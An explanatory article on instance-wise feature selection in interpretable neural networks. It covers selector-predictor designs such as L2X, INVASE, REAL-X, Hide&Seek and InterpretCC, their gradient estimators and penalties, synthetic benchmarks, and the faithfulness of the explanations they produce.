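# Instance-wise feature selection in interpretable neural networks and the faithfulness of its explanations

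## What it means to select features for each prediction

In machine learning, instance-wise feature selection means that a model chooses, separately for each input, which features to use for its prediction. A feature is one recorded property of the input, such as a patient's age, a word in a review or a pixel in an image. A classifier is a model that takes the features and outputs a probability for each possible label, such as whether a borrower will default. Many classifiers are neural networks, which combine all their inputs through thousands or millions of learned weights. People call such a model a black box because nobody can tell from the weights why a particular case received a particular label. In some networks, one part picks a few features, another part predicts from those alone, and the user receives the picked features as the explanation.

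In the older, more common form of feature selection, an analyst picks one subset of features for the whole dataset. The LASSO, a standard statistical method, fits a linear model with a penalty that pushes many coefficients to exactly zero, and the features with nonzero coefficients are the selected ones. This works well when the same features matter for everybody, but often they don't. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of predicting death among patients who arrive at a hospital with chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, images of the heart are the thing to look at. If it is normal, the pain may not come from the heart, and a chest X-ray may be more informative. A fixed subset has to contain troponin, the heart images and the X-ray for every patient, while a subset chosen per patient can leave one of them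 out.

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced "instancewise feature selection" as a way of interpreting models, and most later work follows their split between a selector and a predictor. The selector is a network that takes the whole input and outputs a mask, a list with one number per feature, where 1 means keep the feature and 0 means hide it (some designs allow values in between). The predictor is a network that receives only the kept features and outputs the prediction. Because a network needs an input of fixed length, designers replace each hidden feature, rather than deleting it, with a zero, the feature's average, a special token that no real feature takes, or a random draw from the feature's distribution.

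### The goal and the loss

Write x for the full input, y for the label, S for a set of features and x_S for their values. For each input, the goal is the smallest S for which

p(y | x_S) = p(y | x).

The right-hand side is the probability of the label given all the features. The left-hand side is its probability given only the selected values, averaged over the possible values of the hidden features. When the two are equal, the hidden features add nothing to the prediction for this case. The full set of features always satisfies the equation, so without the word "smallest" the definition would allow selecting every feature in every case. Jethani and colleagues point out that p can stand for either the real process that generated the data or a trained model whose behaviour someone wants to explain.

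The corresponding goal in fixed selection is to find the smallest subset that predicts as well as all the features. *MinShap* (2026) shows that, under standard assumptions, a fixed subset does this exactly when the label is independent of the remaining features given the subset. Finding the smallest one by brute force means searching all 2^p combinations of p features, which is more than eight million for a credit dataset with 23 features. There isn't always a single right answer, either. *A Compositional Kernel Model for Feature Learning* (2025) defines the minimal sufficient set as the features common to every sufficient subset, and notes that it may not exist. If two columns are identical, for example, either one is enough, so neither belongs to every sufficient subset. Choosing features for each case doesn't remove this problem. If a customer's bills for March and April are nearly the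 same, a selector can pick either month with equal justification.

In practice nobody solves the equation exactly. Researchers train the networks to minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing:

loss = average of [−log p(y | x_S)] + λ × average number of kept features.

The first term is the prediction error. It is small when the predictor gives the true label a high probability (about 0.05 at a probability of 0.95) and grows as that probability falls (0.69 at one half). Lowering this error also brings p(y | x_S) closer to p(y | x). The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, equals the error minus a quantity that does not depend on the selector. The second term is a penalty of λ for each kept feature. With λ at zero, the selector can keep every feature without penalty, and with λ very high,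 it keeps none. In between, keeping a feature lowers the loss if it reduces the error by more than λ.

Some designs, such as that of Chen and colleagues, fix the number of kept features at k instead of penalizing each kept feature. A penalty has the advantage of letting the number vary from case to case, which Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019) present in *INVASE* as a main strength of their method. On real data, choosing either k or the penalty means trading sparsity (keeping few features) against accuracy. As a rule of thumb for their image experiments, Jethani and colleagues chose the sparsest setting whose accuracy stayed within 5% of that of a model trained on all the features.

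### Six synthetic functions

For real data nobody knows the correct subset, so researchers turn to artificial data, where they do. The same six functions recur throughout the literature. Each case has eleven features, X1 to X11, all independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^U), and the six datasets differ only in the formula for U, given here as in Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*:

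- Syn1: U = X1 · X2
- Syn2: U = X3² + X4² + X5² + X6² − 4
- Syn3: U = −10 sin(0.2 · X7) + |X8| + X9 + e^(−X10) − 2.4
- Syn4: Syn1 if X11 is below 0, otherwise Syn2
- Syn5: Syn1 if X11 is below 0, otherwise Syn3
- Syn6: Syn2 if X11 is below 0, otherwise Syn3

In the last three datasets X11 is a switch feature (Jethani and colleagues say "control flow feature"): its value decides which other features matter.

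Suppose a Syn4 case has X1 = 2, X2 = −1.5, X3 = 1, X4 = 0.5, X5 = −1, X6 = 0.5 and X11 = −0.4. Since X11 is negative, Syn1 applies. U is 2 × (−1.5) = −3, and the label is 1 with probability 0.95. A correct explanation lists X1, X2 and X11, but not X3 to X6, which have no effect on this case.

If only X11 changes, to 0.7, then Syn2 applies, U is 1 + 0.25 + 1 + 0.25 − 4 = −1.5, and the probability drops to 0.82. The correct list is then X3, X4, X5, X6 and X11.

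X11 belongs on both lists even though neither formula uses it. Someone who knew only that X1 = 2 and X2 = −1.5 could not tell which formula applied and would have to average over both. Syn2 gives a probability of about 0.56 on average, so the best estimate would be 0.75, well short of 0.95, and the equation that defines the goal would not hold. Leaving out X11 raises the expected prediction error from 0.19 to 0.33, so it is worth keeping when λ is 0.1 but not when λ is 0.2. These figures assume that the predictor has no other information about X11. Under joint training, the selector and predictor adapt to each other, and the selection of X1 and X2 can itself reveal information about X11, which is one form of what researchers call leakage.

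The true positive rate is the share of relevant features that a method selects, and the false discovery rate is the share of its selected features that are irrelevant. Ellinson and colleagues ran eight methods twenty times on each of these datasets, with 10,000 cases for training and 10,000 for testing. A random forest, a large collection of decision trees that yields one ranking of features for the whole dataset, was perfect on Syn1 to Syn3. On Syn6 its true positive rate fell to 60% and its false discovery rate rose to 40%. Tuning could not have improved these figures, because the experimenters limited the forest to five features and no fixed list of five can do better on Syn6. A list of X11 and four others gets on average three of the five right. Ellinson and colleagues' own method, which selects features for each case, had a true positive rate of 98% and a false discovery rate of 4%.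 *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) makes the general point that choosing per case can do strictly better than any fixed subset. How much better depends on the data, and the designers of Syn4 to Syn6 built them to make the gap large.

### Other ways to explain a prediction

A more familiar approach, post-hoc explanation, leaves the black box unchanged and explains its predictions afterwards. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), explains a single prediction by making thousands of copies of the input with random words or image patches removed and recording the model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original and allowing only a handful of non-zero coefficients. For a patient whom a model has diagnosed with flu, the result might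 be that sneezing and headache counted for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counted against it. The linear model is an approximation, valid at best near that one patient. LIME is also slow. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took around ten minutes on a laptop, while a trained selector needs only a single pass.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features. SHAP starts from the model's average output, the best guess when no feature is known, then reveals the features one at a time and credits each with the change in the expected output. Because the credit depends on the order, SHAP averages it over all possible orders. These averages are Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, and together with the starting value they add up exactly to the model's output. Computing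 them exactly is rarely feasible, so programs estimate them from a sample of subsets of features. Jethani and colleagues object that LIME and SHAP both fill in missing features independently of the others, which can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, and nobody knows what the model should output for those inputs.

Some networks are also interpretable by design but still use every feature. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) gives each feature its own small network and adds up the outputs, so plots of each network's output against its feature describe the whole model exactly. The design almost matched an ordinary deep network at predicting deaths in intensive care (0.830 against 0.832, where 1 is perfect), but its error on house prices was clearly larger (0.562 against 0.492). Because the outputs are only added, no feature can change the effect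 of another, so a purely additive model can do no better than guess on Syn1, where only the product of X1 and X2 matters.

*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) proposes a design that relaxes that restriction. The prediction is a weighted sum, f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x), where h(x) is a short list of concepts (raw features or learned patterns, such as a diagonal stroke in a handwritten digit) and θ(x) gives each concept's weight for that input. If these weights could vary freely, the model would be as opaque as any other network, so a training penalty keeps them nearly constant among similar inputs, and the model behaves almost linearly around each one. The explanation is the full list of concepts with their weights.

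### Faithfulness and plausibility

All of these methods produce output that people can inspect, and people can easily judge an explanation by whether it looks right. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what determined the model's output.

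An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows how much a faithful explanation can differ from a convincing one. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on twenty photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On new pictures it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. LIME highlighted the snow, which is an absurd way to recognise a wolf but was how the classifier did it. Highlighting the animal's ears and muzzle would have been much more convincing, but false. The faithful explanations were also useful to the 27 graduate students who saw them, all of whom had taken a machine learning course. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

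Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about the opposite case, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible-looking reason that had nothing to do with the forecast. The same problem arises in credit, where American law requires a lender who refuses a loan to state the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that this amounts to requiring faithfulness, because the stated reasons have to be the ones the model's decision was based on.

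An explanation can help people without being faithful, so asking them whether it helps does not test its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg construct a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting would not show how the system reached any of its answers.

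LIME and SHAP describe a model from outside and may describe it wrongly. Instance-wise selection seems to avoid this problem because the predictor receives only the selected features, so its prediction must be based on them. SLDS LMU's *Instance-wise Feature Selection*, a set of lecture slides from Munich, argues that the predictor depends solely on the masked input, so the output of the selection stage is the explanation. Designs such as InterpretCC, for tabular and time-series data, rely on the same reasoning.

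Jacovi and Goldberg would not accept this argument without evidence, because they hold that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, a mechanism by which a network weights parts of its input, which researchers took for an explanation until tests cast doubt on it. A selector needs checking because it processes the entire input, including the features it then hides, and the predictor receives its choice of features along with their values. The argument holds only if that choice gives the predictor no information beyond what the kept values provide.

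## How a network learns to make a yes-or-no choice about each feature

A selector is harder to train than an ordinary network. Neural networks learn by gradient descent. For each batch of cases, a program computes the gradient, a list of how fast the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This works only if a small change in a weight slightly changes the loss. Suppose a selector gives troponin a score of 0.62 and keeps every feature that scores above 0.5. A small change in a weight might raise the score to 0.63, but the mask still has a 1 for troponin, so the predictor receives the same input and the loss stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero and doesn't indicate whether keeping troponin was a good choice.

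Making the choice random removes the problem in theory. If the selector keeps a feature with probability p, and the prediction error is 0.4 with the feature and 0.7 without it, the expected error is 0.4p + 0.7(1 − p). This falls smoothly as p rises, so it has a gradient, and following that gradient to reduce the error raises p. But with many features, computing the expected error means running the predictor on every possible mask. The eleven features of Syn4 have 2,048 masks, and a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit has about 10^236. In practice the program draws one or a few masks per case, and a drawn mask is again a row of zeros and ones with no gradient.

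Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, showed that several well-known methods are versions of one model, whose prediction is an average over masks:

p(y | x) = Σ_s π(s | x) · p(y | x_s).

Here s is a mask, π(s | x) is the probability that the selector draws it, and x_s is the input with the hidden features replaced. L2X (the method in *Learning to Explain*), INVASE and REAL-X (a later method that trains the predictor separately to prevent leakage) all maximise a lower bound on the logarithm of this probability. The bound is the average of the log-probabilities from different masks, which is never larger than the logarithm of the average probability. If two equally likely masks give the true label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the loss of the averaged prediction is 0.36, but the average of the two losses is 0.40. Training on the bound therefore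 discourages a selector from alternating between a good mask and a poor one. The methods differ mainly in how they draw masks, limit the number of features and estimate the gradient.

### L2X and the Gumbel-softmax trick

Chen and colleagues designed L2X in 2018 to explain a model that already exists, so their labels are the probabilities that this model outputs. They look for the k features with the highest mutual information with the label. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and for the selected features it is

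I(X_S; Y) = average of log p(Y | X_S) + a constant.

The true distribution p(Y | X_S) is unknown, so a predictor network q estimates it. The average of log q(Y | X_S) cannot exceed the average of log p(Y | X_S), and the two are equal only when q equals p. The average of log q plus the constant is therefore a variational lower bound, which never exceeds the quantity of interest and which training can raise by adjusting q. Maximising this bound over both networks is the same as minimising the prediction error, with a limit of k features in place of a penalty. In principle every subset needs its own predictor, and there are 462 ways to choose five features out of eleven. L2X uses one network for all subsets and sets the unselected features to zero.

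To draw masks, L2X uses the Gumbel-softmax trick, whose output follows what statisticians call a Concrete distribution. The selector gives each feature a probability p_i, and these add up to 1. For each feature the program draws a random number u_i between 0 and 1, turns it into noise G_i = −log(−log u_i), and computes a weight

C_i = exp((log p_i + G_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + G_j)/τ).

Picking the feature with the largest log p_i + G_i would select feature i with probability exactly p_i. The formula replaces that choice with weights that add up to 1, and the temperature τ determines how close the weights come to selecting a single feature. All the randomness is in the u_i, which do not depend on the network. For given u_i, the weights change smoothly with the probabilities, so ordinary gradient descent works.

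Suppose there are three features and the random numbers are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability p | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| log p | −0.69 | −1.20 | −1.61 |
| Noise G | −0.19 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| log p + G | −0.88 | −0.53 | −1.24 |
| Weight at τ = 1 | 0.322 | 0.455 | 0.223 |
| Weight at τ = 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.969 | 0.001 |

Feature 2 gets the largest weight in this draw, although feature 1 is more probable. At the high temperature, the predictor receives a substantial part of all three features, so hardly any selection takes place. At the low temperature, it receives almost only feature 2.

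Chen and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1. A low temperature makes the gradients erratic. In the example, feature 2's weight changes with log p at a rate of 0.30. The rate would be 2.5 if the two leading sums were tied, and about 0.0005 if they were 1 apart. Most draws would therefore barely change the selector, and a few would change it a lot. At τ = 1, the rate would vary much less, from about 0.25 to 0.20 if there were only those two features.

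To select k features, L2X makes k independent draws and gives each feature the largest weight it received in any draw. If k were 2 and the second draw gave weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the mask would be 0.90, 0.969 and 0.02. Two draws can pick the same feature, which happens 38% of the time with these probabilities, so a training mask sometimes selects fewer than k features. When L2X explains a case, it lists the k features with the highest scores, without random draws, so every explanation has k features.

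No single k is right for every case in Syn4, where half the cases need three features and half need five. The false discovery rate must average at least 20% with k = 5, and the true positive rate can average at most 80% with k = 3. Ellinson and colleagues got results far worse than these limits. With k = 5, L2X had a true positive rate of 44% and a false discovery rate of 65%, and reducing k to 3 lowered the true positive rate to 27% without improving the false discovery rate. In a single run with a million training cases instead of 10,000, the rates were 83% and 32%. Jethani and colleagues got 79% and 22% from only 10,000 cases, using k = 4 and larger networks. The fixed k therefore explains only a small part of L2X's poor results in the first experiment, and the amount of data and the training settings seem to matter more.

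### INVASE and the score function

INVASE, which Yoon and colleagues published in 2019, has no fixed k because its selector decides about each feature separately. The selector outputs a probability p_i for each feature, and these do not have to add up to 1. The program then flips a separate weighted coin for each feature, so the probability of drawing mask s is

π(s | x) = Π_i p_i^(s_i) · (1 − p_i)^(1 − s_i).

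A mask can select any number of features, from none to all, and only the penalty keeps the number low. Each choice is exactly zero or one during training, so the predictor receives each feature either whole or not at all.

For the gradient, INVASE uses the score-function estimator, which reinforcement learning researchers call REINFORCE. It relies on the identity

gradient of E[ℓ(s)] = E[ℓ(s) · gradient of log π(s | x)],

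where E is the average over random masks and ℓ(s) is the loss with mask s. The right-hand side requires the loss only as a number, not its derivative with respect to the mask. The program draws a mask, records the loss and makes that mask less likely in proportion to the loss. Bad masks lose more probability than good ones, so over many draws the good ones win.

The earlier one-feature example shows how noisy this is. Suppose p is 0.5 and the selector computes it by applying a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, to a raw score a. The gradient of log π with respect to a is then s − p. A draw that keeps the feature gives an estimate of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, and a draw that hides it gives 0.7 × (−0.5) = −0.35. The average, −0.075, is the correct gradient, and it is negative, so raising a lowers the error. But half the draws give +0.20, which has the wrong sign.

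INVASE reduces this noise with a third network, the baseline, which reads all the features. The program subtracts the baseline's error from the predictor's:

ℓ̂(x, s) = −[log of the predictor's probability for the true label − log of the baseline's].

Subtracting the baseline's error leaves the average gradient unchanged because that error does not depend on the mask. If the baseline's error is 0.4, the two estimates in the example become 0 and −0.15. Their average is still −0.075, but they are now 0.15 apart instead of 0.55. Senetaire and colleagues confirm that the baseline only reduces this spread and does not change the objective of either the selector or the predictor.

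The three networks train in turn until they stop improving. Researchers call this an actor-critic method. The selector is the actor, which picks masks, and the predictor is the critic, which scores them. In Yoon and colleagues' formulas, the predictor receives the mask as a separate input, along with the kept values.

Some noise remains even with the baseline. A single loss value determines the update for every feature, but that value depends on all the choices together, so it gets harder to tell which choice helped as the number of features grows. Jethani and colleagues found that INVASE trained poorly on handwritten digits and chose much the same pixels whatever the digit.

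### Combining the two with REBAR

REBAR, which Tucker and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps hard masks like INVASE's but uses soft ones to reduce the noise. Jethani and colleagues use it in REAL-X. For a feature that the selector keeps with probability p, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and compute z = [log(p/(1 − p)) + log(u/(1 − u))]/0.1, where 0.1 is the temperature.
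2. Set the hard choice s to 1 if z is above zero and to 0 otherwise. This gives s = 1 with probability p.
3. Draw a second soft value, z̃, at random from those that would have led to the same s.
4. Run the predictor on the hard mask and on both soft masks, after squeezing the soft values into the range from 0 to 1.

If p is 0.3 and u is 0.72, z is 0.97, the hard choice is 1 and the soft value is 0.73. To draw z̃, the program would use a new random number between 0.7 and 1. With h for the predictor's log-probability of the true label, the gradient estimate is

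g = [h(s) − h(z̃)] · ∇log π(s) + ∇h(z) − ∇h(z̃).

Here ∇ means the gradient with respect to the selector's weights. The first term is the score-function estimator with h(z̃) as its baseline. A soft mask that resembles the hard mask usually gives a similar prediction, so the difference between them is small, which keeps the noise low. Unlike INVASE's baseline, h(z̃) depends on the mask, so subtracting it shifts the estimate's average. The last two terms are ordinary gradients through the soft masks, and they cancel that shift exactly. The estimate is therefore correct on average for hard masks, whereas L2X's gradient is correct only for soft masks. The penalty needs no sampling because the expected number of kept features is the sum of the probabilities.

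L2X selects a fixed number of features because it makes k draws. Ellinson and colleagues describe this as a limitation that comes with its Gumbel-softmax relaxation, but REAL-X draws its soft values from the two-category version of the same Concrete distribution, and the number of features it selects varies from case to case. Conversely, Senetaire and colleagues use REBAR with a selector that always keeps a fixed share of the features.

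### Masks between zero and one

Hide&Seek, the 2026 method of Ellinson and colleagues, does not sample masks at all. Its selector outputs a number m_i between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the predictor receives the blend

z_i = m_i · x_i + (1 − m_i) · x̂_i,

where x̂_i is a random draw from that feature's values in the training data, a choice meant to prevent leakage. If m is 0.8, the real value is 2 and the random draw is −1, the predictor receives 1.4. Everything changes smoothly with the selector's weights, so ordinary gradient descent can train both networks together. The penalty applies to the sum of the mask values, since there is no count of kept features to penalise.

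After training, a feature appears in the explanation if its mask value is above 0.5, which can create a mismatch between the explanation and the prediction. A feature with a mask value of 0.45 is left out even though nearly half of its value went into the blend, while one at 0.55 appears as if the predictor had used it in full. The mismatch is harmless if nearly all mask values end up close to 0 or 1. Ellinson and colleagues report that the masks closely followed the true rules on the six synthetic functions, but the method does not force them to do so on other data. A user can check for a mismatch by rounding the mask values and rerunning the predictor to see whether the prediction changes.

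L2X has a similar mismatch, because its predictor trains on soft masks but its explanations list k whole features. In the worked example at the low temperature, the predictor still receives 3% of feature 1. Since L2X replaces hidden features with zero, the predictor gets 0.03 times the feature's value, which has the same sign as the value. In Syn4 to Syn6, only the sign of X11 matters, so a predictor could make some use of X11 in training even when the draw had nominally hidden it. In Hide&Seek, the random replacement would drown out such a small remainder.

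Training can also start with soft masks and gradually lower the temperature, so that the masks are almost hard by the end. *Concrete Autoencoders for Differentiable Feature Selection and Reconstruction* (2019) introduced a method that does this, although it picks one set of features for the whole dataset.

### What training costs

Ellinson and colleagues timed four of these methods on the same computer, measuring the total time each took to train on 10,000 synthetic cases and then predict and explain 10,000 cases.

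| Method | Masks in training | Gradient | Limit on features | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | Soft | Gumbel-softmax | Fixed k | 3 seconds |
| Hide&Seek | Soft | Ordinary | Penalty | 5 seconds |
| REAL-X | Hard | REBAR | Penalty | 76 seconds |
| INVASE | Hard | Score function with baseline | Penalty | 79 minutes |

INVASE took more than 60 times as long as REAL-X and about seven times as long as LIME, which needed 11 minutes. Ellinson and colleagues attribute INVASE's slowness to REINFORCE, but they also trained INVASE for 10,000 epochs, or rounds of training, and REAL-X and Hide&Seek for only 500. INVASE took about half a second per epoch and REAL-X about 0.15 seconds, so most of the gap between them comes from the number of epochs. The networks also differed in size, with about 100,000 weights in INVASE, 57,000 in REAL-X and 3,000 in Hide&Seek.

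INVASE may not need 10,000 epochs, although noisy gradients are a good reason to train for longer. Jethani and colleagues trained it for 1,000 epochs, and it found 80% to 86% of the relevant features on Syn4 to Syn6, compared with 83% to 90% in the longer runs. This comparison is rough because the penalties and network sizes also differed. L2X's three seconds are not much of an advantage, given how badly it selected features in the same experiment.

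### The size and timing of the penalty

The number k sets the length of the explanation directly, while λ influences it only indirectly, by penalizing each selected feature. A value of λ that works well on one dataset can be useless on another. Jethani and colleagues chose values between 0.05 and 0.2 for the synthetic functions and between 5 and 10 for handwritten digits. Ellinson and colleagues had to lower REAL-X's λ when they increased the training data from 10,000 cases to a million. Their formula for Hide&Seek divides λ by the number of features, so a setting of 0.3 with eleven features amounts to a penalty of about 0.027 per feature. Senetaire and colleagues consider the best λ hard to find in practice, and in their main experiments they instead fix the share of features selected, so that it is the same for every method.

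On real data, people usually choose λ by how well the model predicts, but a model tuned this way can select features very poorly. Ellinson and colleagues added 89 irrelevant features to the eleven in the synthetic data, tuned INVASE by its predictions, and arrived at a λ of 1.2. On Syn1, INVASE's F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with the share of selected features that are relevant, was then 0 out of 100. With a λ of 0.6 it was 100, but they could identify that value only because they already knew which features were relevant.

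A penalty can also do harm if it is applied too early. At the start of training, the predictor has not learned to use any feature, so keeping one increases the penalty by λ without reducing the error. The selector therefore learns to hide every feature. The predictor then rarely receives the feature values it needs to learn from, so keeping a feature still doesn't reduce the error. Syn1 is especially vulnerable because X1 and X2 are each useless without the other. If the selector hides one, keeping the other only adds to the penalty, and once both are hidden, restoring just one has the same effect.

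The sigmoid makes this trap even harder to escape. The gradient with respect to a feature's raw score contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.01. The selector therefore learns about 25 times more slowly about a feature it has almost ruled out than about one at p = 0.5. L2X avoids this trap because it has no penalty and each of its k draws must select a feature.

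Hide&Seek avoids it by penalty annealing, which means starting with almost no penalty and raising it during training:

λ_t = (t/T)² · λ_max,

where t is the current epoch and T is the total number. With 500 epochs, the penalty is at 1% of its maximum after 50 epochs and at 25% halfway through. By the time it is strong, the predictor has learned which features help, and hiding one of those raises the error.

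Ellinson and colleagues tested other exponents with the same maximum penalty and averaged the results over 20 runs of each of the six functions. With an exponent of 0.5, which makes the penalty rise quickly early in training, the true positive rate was 38% and the false discovery rate was 5%. The selector dropped most of the relevant features, as one would expect if it had fallen into the trap. A steady rise (an exponent of 1) increased the true positive rate to 78%, and the squared schedule increased it to 98%, with a false discovery rate of 2%. With an exponent of 5, the penalty was weak for most of training, and the false discovery rate rose to 7%.

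Hide&Seek also selected close to the right number of features over a wide range of λ, while INVASE and REAL-X soon selected too few as λ rose. Ellinson and colleagues think annealing is the likely reason. The annealing schedule does not depend on anything else in Hide&Seek, so INVASE and REAL-X could use it too.

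## Gates and feature groups in tabular and time-series models

The methods described so far select individual features. People who act on predictions often think in larger units, such as a student's study habits, so some designs select groups of features instead. InterpretCC, a design for tables, time series and text, has one version that selects individual features, called feature gating, and another that selects groups, called group routing (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2025, *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability Through Global Mixture of Experts*). Its main application is in online courses, where it uses students' clicks in the first 40% of a course to predict who will pass, so that teachers can help those likely to fail.

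### Feature gating

The selector, which Swamy and colleagues call a discriminator network, reads the whole input and gives each feature a raw score a. The program turns this score into a number between 0 and 1 with the two-category form of the Gumbel-softmax trick:

y = sigmoid((a + g₁ − g₂)/τ).

Here g₁ and g₂ are random Gumbel noise and τ is the temperature. The mask keeps the feature if y exceeds a threshold, which the paper also calls τ, and hides it otherwise. The predictor f, which can be any network, takes the masked input M(x) and outputs the prediction f(M(x)). For the course data, f is a recurrent network that reads the weeks in both directions.

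Suppose a student's quiz speed gets a score of 2, the temperature is 1 and the threshold is 0.7. Without noise, y is 0.88 and the feature stays. If g₁ − g₂ is −1.2, y is 0.69 and the feature drops out for that draw. The feature stays in 76% of draws, and would stay in 88% with a threshold of 0.5. A higher threshold therefore shortens the list of selected features even if the scores remain the same.

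The temperature has an equally large effect, so neither it nor the threshold is very informative alone. At a temperature of 10, the same score gives a y of only 0.55, and without noise a feature needs a score of about 8.5 to reach 0.7. Swamy and colleagues found that a temperature of 10 and a threshold of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 worked well on course and medical data.

The threshold brings back the zero gradient that the Gumbel-softmax trick was supposed to remove. *InterpretCC* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes a common remedy, the straight-through estimator. The predictor receives a hard mask of zeros and ones, but the program computes the gradient as if the mask contained the soft values y. This takes little computation, but the gradient is calculated for a mask that the predictor never received, and unlike REBAR, the method has no extra terms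 to correct the error.

A penalty on the mask values keeps the lists short. Swamy and colleagues also tried raising the penalty gradually, as Hide&Seek does, but this improved predictions on only two of their four courses and worsened them on the other two. They kept the constant penalty because they found it more stable.

In one example, the model predicted whether students would pass a ten-week master's course on digital signal processing. Of the 4,012 students, 23% passed. After four weeks the model had 45 features for each student, with one value per week, or 180 numbers. For one student, feature gating kept two features, the average time between attempts at the same quiz and the total time spent on problems, and predicted failure. The explanation consisted of the names of the two features and a plot of each over the four weeks, with curves for the average passing and the average failing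 student.

### Group routing

In group routing, a person first divides the features into K groups. Each group has its own predictor, or expert, which receives only the features in that group. A selector reads all the features and gives each group a weight, and the output is the weighted sum

Σ_i G(x)_i · f_i(M_i(x)),

where G(x)_i is the weight of group i, M_i hides every feature outside the group, and f_i is the group's expert. If the weight is zero, the whole group is ignored. Machine learning researchers call such a system a mixture of experts. Large language models use the same idea in many of their layers to save computation, but InterpretCC makes the choice only once for each case, so a user can read it.

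For the same student, group routing also predicted failure, but it used only the proactivity group. The two features in that group are how many videos from later weeks the student had already watched and how long after release the student usually watched a lecture.

The two explanations have no feature in common. This does not show that either is wrong, because they come from separately trained models, and when features are correlated, several different subsets are often adequate. Still, one explanation would lead a teacher to talk to the student about quizzes, and the other about watching lectures on time.

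The weights are soft during training, so every group keeps a weight above zero and every expert learns from every student's data. Otherwise, an expert that the selector never chose would never become good enough to be chosen. After training, the program applies a hard cutoff, setting weights below the threshold to zero.

Switching from the weighted sum used in training to a threshold can change the prediction. Suppose the weights are 0.75 for proactivity, 0.15 for control and 0.10 for effort, and the three experts put the probability of failure at 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3. The weighted sum is 0.69. With a threshold of 0.5, only proactivity remains, and the formula gives 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60, or 0.80 if the program rescales the remaining weight to 1. The difference is small only if training has pushed most of the weight onto the groups that remain above the threshold. A third version, top-K routing,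 always keeps the two groups with the largest weights.

### Where the groups come from

Swamy and colleagues advise putting features together if a user would respond to them in the same way, and they assign each feature to only one group. For the courses they tried three groupings:

- **By paper.** Features that the same research paper introduced form a group. Swamy and colleagues give the number of papers as ten in the main text but list only four in the appendix.
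- **By pattern.** Education research supplies six headings: effort, consistency, regularity, proactivity, control and assessment.
- **By GPT-4.** The researchers asked this language model to act as a learning scientist and sort the features under headings. It produced six, among them "study patterns" and "video engagement".

For text, the groups are the ten main classes of the Dewey Decimal system, which libraries use to arrange books. A language model converts each word and each Dewey topic into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then each word joins the group that contains its closest topic. "School", for example, is closest to education, which belongs to the social sciences.

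The most obvious problem with a poor grouping is that it can make predictions worse. On a geomatics course, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for passing and failing students) was 70% when features were grouped by paper and 82% when they were grouped by pattern. On a course about household water treatment, grouping by paper worked better. Swamy and colleagues accept that a user might choose groups with little predictive value, because they don't think an accurate prediction is worth having if its explanation is useless.

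Groups can also be too broad to be informative. Of the 44 entries in GPT-4's list, 23 fall under "interaction patterns", so an explanation that names this group rules out only about half the features. In the news articles, the selector chose the "language" group most often, with 18,335 activations. Swamy and colleagues suspect that this group attracts words that have little to do with any Dewey topic, in which case readers learn almost nothing from its name.

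A grouping can also leave features out. The published table of the pattern groups lists 15 measures, but not quiz speed or time on problems, the two features that feature gating chose for the student. If the table is complete, group routing could not have used these features, however informative they were.

Group labels may also be wrong. Swamy and colleagues divided the 30 features of a breast cancer dataset into three groups, which they describe as ten features from each of three cell nuclei. The dataset's documentation instead describes the columns as the mean, standard error and worst value of ten measurements across all the nuclei in an image. By that description, an explanation based on "cell 3" is actually based on the worst values, which a doctor would interpret quite differently.

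Finally, no expert can combine features from different groups. In Syn1, for example, an expert that receives X1 without X2 can do no better than chance. The selector receives both, so it could partly compensate by changing the weights. But then X2 would influence the prediction even when the explanation included only the group containing X1.

In *Instance-wise Feature Grouping*, Masoomi, Wu and colleagues let the network form the groups itself, separately for each case. Their method assigns each of d features to one of k groups, adds up the values within each group, and selects the m most important sums. They designed it with gene data in mind. If two genes carry the same information, an ordinary selector can keep one and drop the other, but a biologist would want to know that they belong together. On images of handwritten digits, with the pixels divided into two groups and one group selected,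 the method's accuracy was 91.6%, compared with 80.5% for L2X.

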